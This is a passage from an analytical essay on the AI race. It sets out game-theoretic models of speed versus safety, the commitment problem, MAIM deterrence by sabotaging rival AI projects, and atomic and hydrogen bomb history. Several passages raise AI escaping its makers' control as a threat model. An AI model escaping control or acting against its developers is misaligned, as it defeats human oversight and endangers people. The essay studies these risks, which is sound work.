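In one case that Emery-Xu and colleagues calculated, public knowledge became more dangerous than private knowledge once decisiveness rose above about 6. At that value, a state ahead by 0.1, a tenth of what it could gain by dropping all its precautions, has a 65 percent chance of winning. At a decisiveness of 1, the same lead gives only a 52 percent chance, so cutting corners to gain it is hardly worthwhile. As decisiveness falls, both sides quickly become more careful if positions are public, but if positions are private, a weak state still suspects that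 it is behind and keeps taking risks.

Emery-Xu and colleagues relate this reasoning to historical cases. Argentina and Brazil could have built nuclear weapons but had little hope of catching the established nuclear powers, whose strength was public knowledge, and neither took the risk of racing. North Korea, which was more hostile, took that risk. South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret, and no rival raced to match it.

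These cases illustrate the model rather than test it, because each has other possible explanations. Argentina and Brazil, for example, also had to consider international retaliation. South Africa is an awkward example of a close race, since it was always far behind the two superpowers.

Decisiveness can also change during a race. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons. Nobody could tell how much extra effort would help, and scientists in several countries were still publishing important results. By 1942 the American and British governments could estimate how long the remaining work would take. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the United States then put more money into speed and relatively less into safety. If AI follows this pattern, the pressure to favor speed over safety will rise as the route to superintelligence becomes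 clearer.

Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness, or how reliably extra effort produces an advantage, to be high when a new technology is an improved version of an existing one, and low when researchers have to search widely for an idea that works. If more computing power and better versions of today's methods are enough for superintelligence, a month of extra work will bring a fairly predictable advantage. If superintelligence requires ideas nobody has had yet, as Leicht expects, a developer that is behind could get lucky, and cutting corners would help less. The pressure to cut corners might then fall after the first transformative AI, at least until someone found the missing idea.

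Any agreement to slow down needs some way for rivals to inspect each other. But if inspections revealed that two companies were almost level, and both thought a small lead would decide the race, the companies could become less careful. An agreement would therefore have to limit speed as well as provide information.

### How far away the finish seems

Competitors may also behave differently if they expect a race to last months rather than decades. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) compares races of different lengths. Companies earn something in every round and compete for a large final prize. A careless company avoids the cost of safety and moves s times as fast as a careful one, but with probability p a setback destroys everything it has earned. Over time, companies copy whichever strategy has been more successful.

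In a short race, the final prize matters far more than the earnings along the way. Two careful companies share the prize equally, and so do two careless ones, but the careless pair finish s times sooner and keep their winnings with probability 1 − p. Both companies therefore do better if both are careful whenever 1 > s × (1 − p), which means

p > 1 − 1/s

But a careless company that faces a careful one takes the whole prize. Because of this temptation, carefulness spreads only if the risk is much higher:

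p > 1 − 1/(3s)

If careless companies are one and a half times as fast as careful ones, these thresholds are 33 and 78 percent. At any risk between the two thresholds, the companies would be better off if they were all careful, but they end up careless. Han and colleagues find that this range widens when more companies compete.

In a long race the prize is so distant that ordinary earnings matter more. With the same payoffs per round as in the later experiment, two careful companies earn 1 each. A careless company facing a careful one earns 2.4, but if the risk of a setback is 60 percent, it keeps this only four times in ten and so averages 0.96. Being careful is then slightly better, even for a company that could take advantage of its rival. At this level of risk, companies are therefore careful in a long race, although they would all be careless in a short one. If the risk is low, companies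 in a long race may be more careful than is best for society.

So the pressure on AI companies after the first transformative AI depends on how close superintelligence seems then. Companies with large revenues will have good reason to protect them if it seems decades away, but if it seems months away, the next short race will begin at once. Lifland and colleagues' forecasts point to a short race. But revenues are also growing fast, and the more a company earns each month, the larger the prize must be for it to risk what it already has.

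Han and colleagues' model can't show how a single race changes as the end approaches, because its companies choose a strategy for the whole race and react only to each other. It also treats AI supremacy as one race, although Han and colleagues acknowledge that AGI would probably require success in several races of different lengths. A company could therefore be in a short race for automated research and a long one for robotics, and have good reason to be reckless in the first and careful in the second.

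## Government involvement and the precedent of the atomic and hydrogen bombs

When governments enter the race, V, the difference in value between winning and losing, becomes far larger, because a government that loses may fear for its country's survival, while a company may go bankrupt. L, the loss in a disaster, also rises, because a government is responsible for a whole country. Under the formula r = Δp × V / L, government involvement therefore makes the race more intense only if fear of the rival raises V by a larger factor than fear of the technology raises L.

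Governments can add money to the AI race, but their legal, military and intelligence powers matter more. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) puts the cost of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, at 0.4 percent of American GDP. The same share today would be a little over $100 billion a year, and the largest American technology companies already spend more than that on data centres. But governments can also classify research, seize chips and electricity, and spy on a rival's programme or destroy it. Agreements between great powers are also harder to enforce than contracts between companies, because no court can force a great power to keep a treaty.

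Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, disagree about whether speed makes such a race more dangerous. RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, commissioned the volume. In her chapter, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that governments are most likely to misjudge each other in the long, unclear period before AGI, because they can't measure a rival's progress in secret code the way they can count its missiles. A faster race might therefore be safer if governments could follow each other's progress. Racing governments are unlikely to allow such openness, and Kreps admits that an open country could lose out to a secretive one. Her argument is about wars that start through misunderstanding, so it is little help in judging when governments are most tempted to skip safety work.

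The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage thinks speed itself is the problem. He reports that AI companies used to hold back finished models for many months, whereas by 2025 outside testers often had only days or weeks to test a model. The safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each allowed the company to relax its safeguards if others did. Brundage expects governments to come under the same pressure as they adopt AI for defence, because moving more cautiously than a rival will seem too great a disadvantage.

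### A promise the winner need not keep

The most important difference between companies and states is what political scientists call the commitment problem. It arises when one side expects to become much stronger and cannot credibly promise to be generous afterwards. James Fearon described it in a 1995 article as one reason rational governments may fight a war that leaves both worse off.

Imagine two equally strong countries that share influence worth 100. A war would cost each of them 20. The argument then runs as follows:

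1. At peace, each country has 50. If they fought now, each would win half the time and could expect 50 − 20 = 30, so both prefer peace.
2. One country is about to build superintelligence. Once it has done so, it can take almost everything and leave its rival with 5.
3. To avoid a war, the rising country promises to keep sharing equally.
4. After it has won, nobody can make it keep the promise. Its rival foresees this and values the promise at 5.
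5. The rival compares 5 with the 30 it can expect from fighting now, and attacks.

Attacking is better for the rival because the influence it expects to lose, 45, is greater than the damage from war. If nuclear retaliation raised that damage to 60, fighting would be worth −10 and the rival would wait. It would also wait if it expected to keep 40 after losing the race. The commitment problem therefore leads to war only if a country expects a large, permanent loss and can still prevent it without suffering unbearable damage.

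Speeding up one's own programme usually requires less sacrifice than a war, so this fear is likely to cause haste before it causes an attack. The leading country also has a reason to hurry because it is vulnerable until it finishes. Both effects should be strongest near superintelligence, when a permanent defeat seems most plausible, which supports the rising-pressure view. AI that spread gradually through the economy would give the country behind more time to adapt.

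Rendall and colleagues suggest that governments might hesitate to attack a rival's AI programme but could still do so. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it is very close, and a cyberattack might not stop the programme. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, so either would hesitate to bomb the other's data centres over what looks like harmless research. But the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and a government might take that risk again if its rival's AI were visibly improving itself. Concern about a rival's AI could also make a crisis over Taiwan more dangerous, because Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

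The problem could also become easier to solve. Rendall and colleagues mention that AGI might help countries monitor agreements and make binding commitments. If a future winner could commit itself to restraint, its rival would have less reason to race or attack. But the tools would have to exist, and both sides would have to trust them, before anyone gained a decisive lead.

### How much a nuclear power can lose

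In his chapter of the RAND volume, Fearon argues that AGI is unlikely to leave a nuclear power at its rival's mercy. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make an invasion far too dangerous. To disarm a well-prepared nuclear power, an attacker would have to destroy its submarines, mobile launchers and hidden warheads almost simultaneously, without ever having rehearsed the whole operation. Even a perfect missile defence would not stop a country from smuggling bombs into its enemy's cities.

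Fearon compares war between great powers before 1945 to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. A conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The weaker country can win if it cares more about the outcome. In the example above, losing the AI race might then leave a country with 40 instead of 5, so it would have little reason to attack or to take large risks with its own AI.

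If leaders accepted this argument, they would hurry less at both stages. Fearon allows some exceptions, such as AI that could control the minds of a country's leaders, though he considers this fanciful. A more realistic worry is that governments will respond to better AI by building more nuclear weapons and controlling them in riskier ways, even if those weapons still deter an attack.

Leaders may also not accept the argument, and their beliefs matter even if they are wrong. Another contributor, Karl Mueller, therefore advises the leading country not to exaggerate AGI's military value, but notes that companies seeking investment have strong reasons to exaggerate it.

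He also doubts that every country behind in the race will feel desperate. China might let the United States reach AGI first, steal or copy the results, and concentrate on using them better. Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, likewise find no clear evidence that China is racing to superintelligence. They add that the United States has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports to China, which a government would be unlikely to do if it believed a few months could decide its survival.

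### A race that defeats its own purpose

People who argue for a national race usually assume that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept this assumption for the sake of argument and conclude that, if it is true, racing is self-defeating. They also assume that governments are rational, understand what superintelligence could do and care most about survival.

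The first obstacle to winning such a race is war. If one country's superintelligence would leave a rival at its mercy, the rival has good reason to attack before the system is finished. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways the leader could avoid an attack. The rival might not understand the danger, but then it would not be racing either. The leader might keep its project secret, but the enormous data centres and electricity it needs would be hard to hide. Or the rival might hold back because it still expects to win, but that requires a race so close that the leader has no time to spare for safety.

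The rival becomes more desperate as the United States' lead grows, which is a serious problem for Aschenbrenner's hope that the United States could build up a comfortable lead and use part of it to work on safety.

A country that avoided war could still lose control of its AI, especially if the AI improved fast enough to give the country a decisive advantage. A system able to defeat the world's armies would also be a deadly threat to its makers if it escaped. If it stayed under control, the few people in charge of it could overthrow their own government, so an American project meant to protect democracy from China might end democracy in the United States.

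Katzke and Futerman argue that governments therefore face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back as long as the other does. These are their illustrative payoffs, with the two unequal ones swapped from their table to match their text:

| A country's choice | If its rival holds back | If its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 10 | 0 |
| Race | 2 | 1 |

If p is the chance that the rival holds back, restraint is worth 10p and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p). Restraint is better whenever p is more than one-ninth, or about 11 percent. So inspections would not have to be perfect to make an agreement worthwhile.

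The result depends on the payoff for racing alone. If that payoff rose from 2 to 9 as superintelligence came within reach, a country would hold back only if it were more than 50 percent sure that its rival would too. If the payoff rose above 10, the country would race even if its rival were certain to hold back. Katzke and Futerman expect the dangers of racing to keep this payoff low, but a government confident in its engineers might disagree.

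Another example in *The Manhattan Trap* shows how a rival's progress can increase the risk a government accepts. Suppose the United States thinks its own superintelligence has a 10 percent chance of escaping control. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build one, which it considers just as bad whether or not China controls it. The United States therefore goes ahead. By the same reasoning, if China's chance rose to 60 percent, the United States would accept any risk of losing control below 60 percent. The paper's argument is a good reason to agree on restraint early, but it also implies that governments without an agreement will take more risks near the end of the race.

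The RAND volume is less optimistic about inspections. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, because military and civilian uses look alike and inspectors would see too many secrets. They propose instead that leading countries and companies agree to make military AI recognisably different from civilian AI. Katzke and Futerman agree that AI in general is hard to control, but think a superintelligence project would stand out because of its size. That would be easier to believe if governments ran such projects separately, but the companies now closest to superintelligence use similar data centres for their research and commercial products.

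### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They propose using the temptation to attack to encourage restraint. Under mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), each great power would threaten to disable any rival project that seemed about to gain control of superintelligence. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could start a nuclear war without being destroyed in return.

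According to Delaney's summary in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, the proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues rests on a forecast that great powers will fear for their survival and attack a rival's data centres or the power stations that supply them. Under the proposal, governments would agree on a series of escalating responses, so that a dispute would begin with spying or quiet sabotage and reach missile strikes only as a last resort. Countries would also build data centres away from cities, allow inspections and avoid protecting their projects so heavily that only missiles could stop them.

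The clearest trigger would be AI doing all the research that produces better AI, which *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) calls an intelligence recursion. If the threat worked, governments would slow down at the point where, on the rising-pressure view, they would speed up. A country would gain little from skipping a month of safety tests if its rivals then destroyed the project.

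MAIM's threat works only if a rival can attack in time. If a recursion takes six months to produce superintelligence and a rival needs two months to notice, decide and attack, the rival can stop it. If the recursion takes only one month, a country that starts in secret will finish before the rival can attack. Michael Mazarr, a RAND researcher, similarly objects in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that a country able to sprint to superintelligence before the attack could then prevent it. Under those conditions, MAIM would encourage countries to move quickly and secretly near the end.

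Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion would take months or years according to most forecasts, and that governments could choose an earlier trigger if necessary. An earlier trigger would be safer but harder to recognise. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through a thousand small steps, with no obvious moment to attack. He also doubts that either the United States or China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons.

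A group of RAND researchers that includes Mazarr also objects that a government that stops its own project ends up about as badly off as one whose project is destroyed by a rival, so a determined government might as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would still be useful, because the government would have to spend money on protection and might choose a less alarming kind of research. This would slow the government down, but restrain it much less than the name MAIM implies.

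The AI commentator Zvi, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, adds that deterrence requires each government to take superintelligence seriously, know that its rivals do too, and expect them to risk a war over it. North Korea built nuclear weapons because it correctly bet that nobody would go far enough to stop it. He also questions what a few months of sabotage would achieve. If the leader were only two months ahead, sabotage could put the saboteur in front, which would give the victim a strong reason to strike back.

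Deterrence could also become more dangerous with time. *Against racing to AGI* favours it as a way to slow both sides, but warns that AI may make projects much harder to sabotage. If only a missile strike could stop a rival's project, each government would have to choose between doing nothing and starting an open war.

Mazarr would prefer the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, and to protect their data centres and public services so well that an attack would achieve little. Each would also keep up in AI, so that neither feared a sudden defeat. This would calm the race if progress really is gradual, but otherwise the commitment problem would undermine the promise not to attack.

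### The first atomic bomb

The United States began its atomic programme because it feared a German bomb. In August 1939, Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Franklin Roosevelt that Germany might be able to build one. The American army took charge of the work in 1942, and by the end of the war the project had cost about $2 billion. The Allies also sabotaged the German programme, much as states would sabotage rival AI projects under MAIM. In February 1943, Norwegian commandos blew up equipment at the Vemork plant, which supplied Germany with heavy water for its reactor experiments, and American bombers attacked the plant that November.

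By then the Allies were the only serious competitors in the race. Germany had decided in 1942 not to attempt a full-scale bomb programme, although the Allies did not know this. In November 1944, an American intelligence team found papers in Strasbourg that showed how little the Germans had achieved. After learning that Germany had given up, the physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Los Alamos laboratory, where scientists were designing the bomb, but almost all of his colleagues stayed.

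The American atomic bomb project began out of fear that Germany would build a bomb first, but it continued after Germany surrendered on May 8, 1945, and tested its first bomb on July 16. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory, testified in 1954 that its staff had never worked harder to speed up the project than between the German surrender and the bombing of Japan. They hurried most just before the finish, as the first-peak view predicts, but not because a competitor was close. The United States was still at war with Japan, and President Harry Truman was about to meet Stalin at Potsdam.

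The atomic bomb project moved fast, but at least one of its leaders set a limit on the risk he would accept. Some physicists had wondered whether an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, who helped lead the project, later told the writer Pearl Buck that he would have stopped the work if the chance had been more than about three in a million. The physicist Hans Bethe, who had examined the question, insisted afterwards that it had never been a real possibility. Still, officials in an AI race who accepted a 10 percent risk of losing control would be exceeding Compton's limit by a factor of more than 30,000.

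### The hydrogen bomb

The United States relaxed after its victory and had only about 50 atomic bombs in 1948. The physicist Edward Teller had been promoting the far more powerful hydrogen bomb since 1942, but the government gave it little priority. The prospect of a more powerful weapon did not cause a race while the United States felt safely ahead.

Two weeks after the bombing of Hiroshima, Stalin ordered an all-out effort to build an atomic bomb. From 1949, the Soviet plutonium plant at Mayak poured radioactive waste into the Techa River, which villagers downstream drank from. The Soviet Union was more willing to endanger people after losing the race than we would expect if the race had peaked with the first bomb.

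The United States and the Soviet Union also failed to agree on how to control atomic energy. In June 1946 the United States proposed putting it under an international authority, but would give up its own bombs only after the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the American bombs destroyed first. Each side wanted the other to trust a promise that could later be broken.

On August 29, 1949, the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb. American intelligence had considered mid-1953 the most likely date. Some American officials and scientists then called for a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, and the Atomic Energy Commission asked its General Advisory Committee, which Oppenheimer chaired, for advice.

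All eight members who attended the October meeting opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Six wanted the United States never to build it, partly because it could kill civilians on an almost unlimited scale. The physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi proposed asking other countries to join the United States in pledging not to develop it. They thought the United States would probably detect a test by anyone who broke the pledge, and could retaliate with its atomic bombs.

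On January 31, 1950, Truman asked his senior advisers whether the Russians could build the hydrogen bomb. They said yes, and he decided within minutes to go ahead. His decision illustrates the commitment problem, because he saw little value in American restraint if the Soviet Union might build the bomb anyway, and he had no promise from Stalin that he could trust.

Scientists were ordered to hurry, but they did not yet have a workable design for the hydrogen bomb. Calculations in 1950 showed that Teller's original design would probably fail, and he and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found one that would work only in early 1951. In 1952 the science adviser Vannevar Bush and others urged the government to postpone the first test and seek a ban on such tests. The government refused, and on November 1, 1952, the United States exploded a device with a force of about 10 megatons, roughly 700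 times that of the Hiroshima bomb.

The Soviet Union tested a smaller bomb that used some fusion in August 1953 and a true two-stage hydrogen bomb on November 22, 1955. In March 1954, an American test called Castle Bravo produced 15 megatons, about two and a half times the expected yield, because its designers had misjudged one of the materials. Its fallout sickened people in the Marshall Islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

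| Measure | Atomic bomb | Hydrogen bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Time from the start of the full-scale American programme to its first test | 35 months | 33 months |
| Time until the Soviet Union tested a comparable weapon | 49 months | 37 months |
| Main American motive at the start | Fear of a German bomb | Fear of a Soviet hydrogen bomb |
| Advice from leading government scientists | Mostly to go ahead | To refuse a crash programme |

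The two programmes took almost the same amount of time, so speed does not clearly favour either view. The atomic project was the greater emergency effort, because the United States built a whole industry from nothing during a world war. The hydrogen bomb is better evidence of a government overriding warnings. But most of those warnings concerned the weapon's morality and usefulness, so ignoring them is not quite the same as accepting a higher risk of accidents.

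Warhead numbers peaked much later, at about 31,000 for the United States in 1967 and about 40,000 for the Soviet Union in 1986. These peaks support neither view, because the arsenals could grow while the reward for moving quickly shrank. Once each side could destroy the other, another thousand warheads hardly changed who would win. The two governments banned most nuclear tests in 1963 and limited missiles in 1972. Rendall and colleagues mention that the United States even told the Soviet Union about the locks it used to prevent unauthorised launches.

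American pressure seems to have depended more on how close the rival was than on how much there was to gain. It was high when Germany seemed close, low during the American monopoly, and high again after the Soviet test. The haste of mid-1945 is an exception. Otherwise, the pattern resembles the two-step race, in which competitors work hardest when they are level near the end. This suggests that a second peak is likely only if the follower catches up.

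The history also weakens the claim that a country facing defeat will attack. The United States did not bomb the Soviet programme while it was the only country with the bomb, although some people, including the philosopher Bertrand Russell, argued for threatening war. American officials considered crippling China's programme in the 1960s but did not stop China from testing a bomb in 1964. Countries have attacked nuclear programmes in Iraq and Iran, neither of which had a bomb to retaliate with.

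### Where the comparison fails

The leader in AI can use its best system to build the next one, whereas an atomic bomb could not do any of the research for a hydrogen bomb. A gap like the four years between the first American and Soviet atomic bombs might therefore never close in AI if the leader's research kept accelerating.

The hydrogen bomb also gave the United States less of an advantage than its power suggests. By 1952 the Soviet Union already had atomic weapons, and a much larger American bomb could not reliably disarm it. Supporters of the rising-pressure view expect superintelligence to disarm the other side. If Fearon is right that it would fail, superintelligence is more like the hydrogen bomb and is worth less than they think.

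Fear of disaster may also restrain governments less in an AI race. Tan compares the two cases with a formula. In a nuclear standoff, let π be the chance that a surprise attack destroys all the enemy's weapons, V the value of success and D the damage from retaliation. Ignoring the cost of the attack itself, it pays only if

V > (1 − π) × D / π

If the damage D is 1,000, V has to exceed 1,000 when the attack has an even chance of success and 9,000 when the chance is only 10 percent. Doubling D doubles both thresholds, so more destructive weapons make an attack less attractive. In Tan's AI race, D does not affect the decision because waiting does not protect a country from its rival's AI. Waiting does help in a nuclear crisis, since both sides survive if neither attacks.

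Nuclear tests were also hard to hide. Fermi and Rabi could propose a pledge without inspectors because a large explosion leaves traces that aircraft can collect thousands of miles away. A government checking a similar pledge on AI would have to know what was running inside its rival's data centres, because an AI that has begun to improve itself leaves no such traces.

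## Whether shared danger makes rivals slow down

Rivals might slow down late in the race because a disaster would ruin all of them. AI becomes more dangerous as it approaches superintelligence, and at some point even a company that badly wants to win might prefer to wait. Supporters of the first-peak and rising-pressure views tend to overlook this possibility.

Rivals can slow down while remaining just as eager to win. Suppose a company has a race intensity of 2.5 percent, meaning it will accept up to 2.5 percent of extra risk to gain a month. It will skip a month of tests on its current system if that adds a risk of 0.5 percent, but it will run the same tests on a later system if skipping them would add 5 percent. Its race intensity is the same, and it slows down only because hurrying has become more dangerous. A late slowdown would therefore make the race safer, but it wouldn't prove that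 the pressure to win had eased.

### Danger matters only if the rival might stop

Tan argues that a shared disaster gives a racer no reason to hold back. The essay *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* argues that a large enough danger makes it rational for both sides to pause. Both arguments are valid, but they depend on different assumptions about what the rival will do.

In the essay's game, two countries decide whether to build superintelligence. If neither builds it, each gets 0. If either does, there is a chance p of a disaster that costs each of them D. Otherwise the winner gains W and the loser loses W. If both build, each is equally likely to win. A country can then expect the following results:

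| A country's choice | If its rival pauses | If its rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 0 | −(1 − p) × W − p × D |
| Build | (1 − p) × W − p × D | −p × D |

If the rival builds, the country faces the same expected loss from disaster, p × D, whatever it does. That loss cancels out, as in Tan's model, and building is better at any risk short of certain disaster. If the rival pauses, the country can avoid the disaster by pausing too, which is better whenever

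p > W / (W + D)

A 10 percent risk of disaster is enough to make pausing worthwhile if the disaster is 9 times as bad as winning is good, and a 1 percent risk is enough if it is 99 times as bad.

A country seldom knows whether its rival will pause. We can use the same payoffs, in which a disaster is 9 times as bad as winning is good, to calculate how confident the country must be that its rival will pause to be better off pausing too.

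| Chance of disaster | Confidence needed that the rival will pause |
|---|---|
| 15% | 63% |
| 20% | 44% |
| 30% | 26% |
| 40% | 17% |

The greater the danger, the less rivals need to trust each other to hold back, but they need some trust in every case except one, which the essay's author discusses in the comments. If the loser's AI could also cause a disaster, joining the race would add to the danger, so a country might hold back even if its rival did not.

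The threshold also depends on who is deciding. One commenter points out that a leader might hope superintelligence will cure ageing, and so see winning as a way to avoid death and live more or less forever. If that leader valued winning as much as they feared disaster, they would want to pause only if the risk of disaster were above 50 percent.

Researchers at RAND reached similar conclusions. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that choose between normal and accelerated development. Cooperation becomes more stable when the perceived downsides of AGI outweigh the advantage of being first, although both countries may still race. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) finds that cumulative risks, such as misuse and the spread of dangerous systems, could also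 create conditions for cooperation.

Tan replies that Abraham and colleagues describe countries that have not started to race, whereas in his model the race is under way and each side assumes the other is accelerating. If he is right, shared danger is more likely to prevent a race than to end one. But Tan's model ends when someone deploys AGI, so neither side can slow down first and see whether the other follows.

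### A race against a safety threshold

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh model two companies that can respond to each other. Each chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (full speed) and can change it at any moment. A company's capability is the sum of its past progress, and the frontier is the capability of the more capable company.

Meanwhile a safety threshold, the level of capability that safety researchers and institutions can handle, advances at a fixed speed g, which is slower than full speed. There is no danger while the frontier stays at or below this threshold. Beyond it, the companies face a hazard, meaning the chance per unit of time that a disaster happens, given that it has not happened yet. The hazard never falls as the frontier moves further beyond the threshold, and it usually rises. A disaster permanently ends both companies'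 profits. Until then, each company earns

profit = e^(α × own capability − β × rival's capability)

When a company advances at full speed, its own profit rises at the rate α and its rival's profit falls at the rate β. Since α is larger than β, both companies earn more when they advance together. Each wants to maximize its total future profit, discounted for delay and for the chance that a disaster comes first.

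Fudenberg and Koh compare two strategies. Under racing, both companies always go at full speed. Under pacing, a company that is behind races to catch up, while the leader decides when to slow down and wait for the other. Once they are level at the safety threshold, they advance at the speed of safety research. If they are level a little beyond the threshold, they pause until safety research catches up.

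Suppose, for illustration, that α is 30 percent a year, β is 20 percent and safety advances at half of full speed. Profits then grow by 10 percent a year if both companies race and by 5 percent if both pace. If the hazard λ is the same everywhere beyond the threshold, there are three possibilities:

| Hazard beyond the threshold | General condition | Strategies that can last |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5% a year | λ < (1 − g) × (α − β) | Only racing |
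| 5 to 15% a year | Between the two limits | Racing or pacing |
| Above 15% a year | λ > (1 − g) × α | Only pacing |

Below 5 percent, the extra growth from racing is worth more than the danger it brings, so either company would abandon a shared slow pace. Between 5 and 15 percent, the companies would rather both go slowly, but each will race if it expects the other to. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples from this range, a leader that slowed down until a racing rival caught up earned about 1.5 percent less than if it had raced.

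When the danger is above 15 percent, a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does. It gives up half of its 30 percent growth, but the danger it avoids outweighs that loss. This is the strongest argument for a late slowdown, since danger that grows with capability could move companies from the first row of the table to the last.

Faster AI research could keep rivals from slowing down. If full speed doubled while safety research kept its old pace, the two limits would rise from 5 and 15 percent to 15 and 45 percent, because companies would gain more by moving faster than safety research. The danger would then have to triple to produce the same restraint. If safety research also doubled its pace, the limits would only double, which is the same danger for each step of progress. AI-accelerated development makes pacing harder unless AI also speeds up safety research or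 the danger grows even faster than progress.

Companies may also be unwilling to wait if safety has fallen too far behind. In the example, with a hazard of 10 percent a year and a discount rate of 25 percent, two evenly matched companies would pause if safety needed up to about 1.8 years to catch up, but would keep racing if it needed longer. Their existing systems would remain dangerous during a pause, so in a long one they would give up growth and still face the danger for years. An agreement that begins too late may therefore fail even though both companies can see the danger.

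Fudenberg and Koh assume that companies care only about their own profits. Companies that also cared about harm to other people would find pacing easier. But no company in the model can spend money to move the safety threshold. The threshold moves at a fixed speed, which rules out AI transforming safety research halfway through the race.

### Progress that rivals cannot see

A company can secretly exceed the agreed pace if its rival sees only the models it releases. Fudenberg and Koh add this possibility by assuming that an internal model becomes public, and begins to earn money and cause danger, only after a fixed lag. Each company keeps to the agreed pace until it sees that its rival has gone faster, then races forever.

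A company that breaks an agreement to slow down can go at full speed until its rival reacts. If the rival takes six months to react and the agreed pace is half of full speed, the company that cheated gains a lead worth three months of full-speed progress. The rival can then go at full speed too, but it can never close the gap.

When the danger is greater, pacing can survive a longer lag before companies notice a rival pulling ahead. With the same invented figures, it survives a lag of about six months at a hazard of 6 percent a year, 20 months at 8 percent and three years at 10 percent. Above 15 percent, it survives any lag. But faster progress makes any given lag more harmful, because a company can build a larger lead before anyone notices.

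Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the lag. In models where each team decides only once, openness could make close rivals less careful, but no team can reward a rival for slowing down. When companies can respond to what they learn, openness makes it easier for them to slow down together.

### Why companies might stop, and why they might not

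At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor joined. Amodei agreed but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) try to explain why. In their model, two companies advance at the same speed until they stop for good. Only developing new technology is dangerous, so once both have stopped, they can keep earning money from what they have built without further risk.

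Suppose again that a company's own progress raises its profit by 30 percent a year and its rival's lowers it by 20 percent. The hazard starts at 5 percent a year and doubles every year. If each company sees at once when the other stops, the argument runs as follows:

1. When the hazard reaches 30 percent, a company whose rival has stopped gains nothing by continuing, because the danger cancels out the growth in its own profits.
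2. If either company stops at that point, the other will see this and stop too.
3. Each company knows this, so it can stop without fear of falling behind.
4. Neither company goes any further.

Both companies therefore stop after about 2.6 years. If they could have agreed on a common stopping point, they would have stopped after one year, when the hazard reached 10 percent, because each company's progress also reduces its rival's profits. The chance of a disaster before they stop is about 30 percent in the race and 7 percent with a common stopping point. Perfect visibility ends the race, but much later than both companies would like.

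If companies are slow to learn that a rival has stopped, each would rather stop second, because the one that continues gains slightly better technology in the meantime. Both may therefore keep racing for a while. This extra delay is short if companies detect a stop quickly, but if detection is very slow, stopping first is no longer worthwhile, so they may race until a disaster occurs.

A delay in learning that a rival has stopped can keep rivals racing forever by itself only if it is very long. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, continued development would cause a disaster after one year on average, and racing forever is self-sustaining only if news of a stop takes more than 15 years on average to arrive. Slow detection is a much smaller obstacle to stopping in this example than their general result might suggest.

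Distrust is more damaging. Suppose each company fears that its rival will never stop. In the same example, with an average delay of two years, the companies may race to disaster unless each sees at least a 17 percent chance that its rival is willing to stop. If the hazard were 40 percent lower, that threshold would rise to 38 percent. As in the essay's game, companies need less trust to hold back when the danger is greater.

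Faster detection can even make matters worse. Suppose each company thinks there is only an 8 percent chance that its rival would ever stop.

| Average time to detect that a rival has stopped | What the companies may do |
|---|---|
| More than 28 months | Stop together on a known date, or race until disaster |
| 7 to 28 months | Race until disaster |
| Less than 7 months | Stop, because each can expect a willing rival to follow soon |

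In the middle row, a company can check on its rival easily enough that it prefers waiting for proof that the rival has stopped over stopping on the agreed date. But if both companies wait, neither stops. Better monitoring could therefore undermine an informal understanding before monitoring is good enough to support a reliable one.

### How much of the hurry comes from the prize

In Gan's model, a disaster would destroy what all three companies hope to earn, yet they finish the race in 18 months. Under a common rule that maximised their joint profits, they would take 69 months.

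Gan gives two reasons why separate companies go so much faster. First, a company that arrives early is more likely to win the prize. Second, each company considers what it would lose in a catastrophe that its own research caused, but ignores what its two rivals would lose. The table shows what happens when Gan removes each cause.

| What drives the companies | Computing power used for capability research | Length of the race | Chance of catastrophe |
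|---|---|---|---|
| Contest and uncounted harm | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Contest only | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Uncounted harm only | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Neither | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

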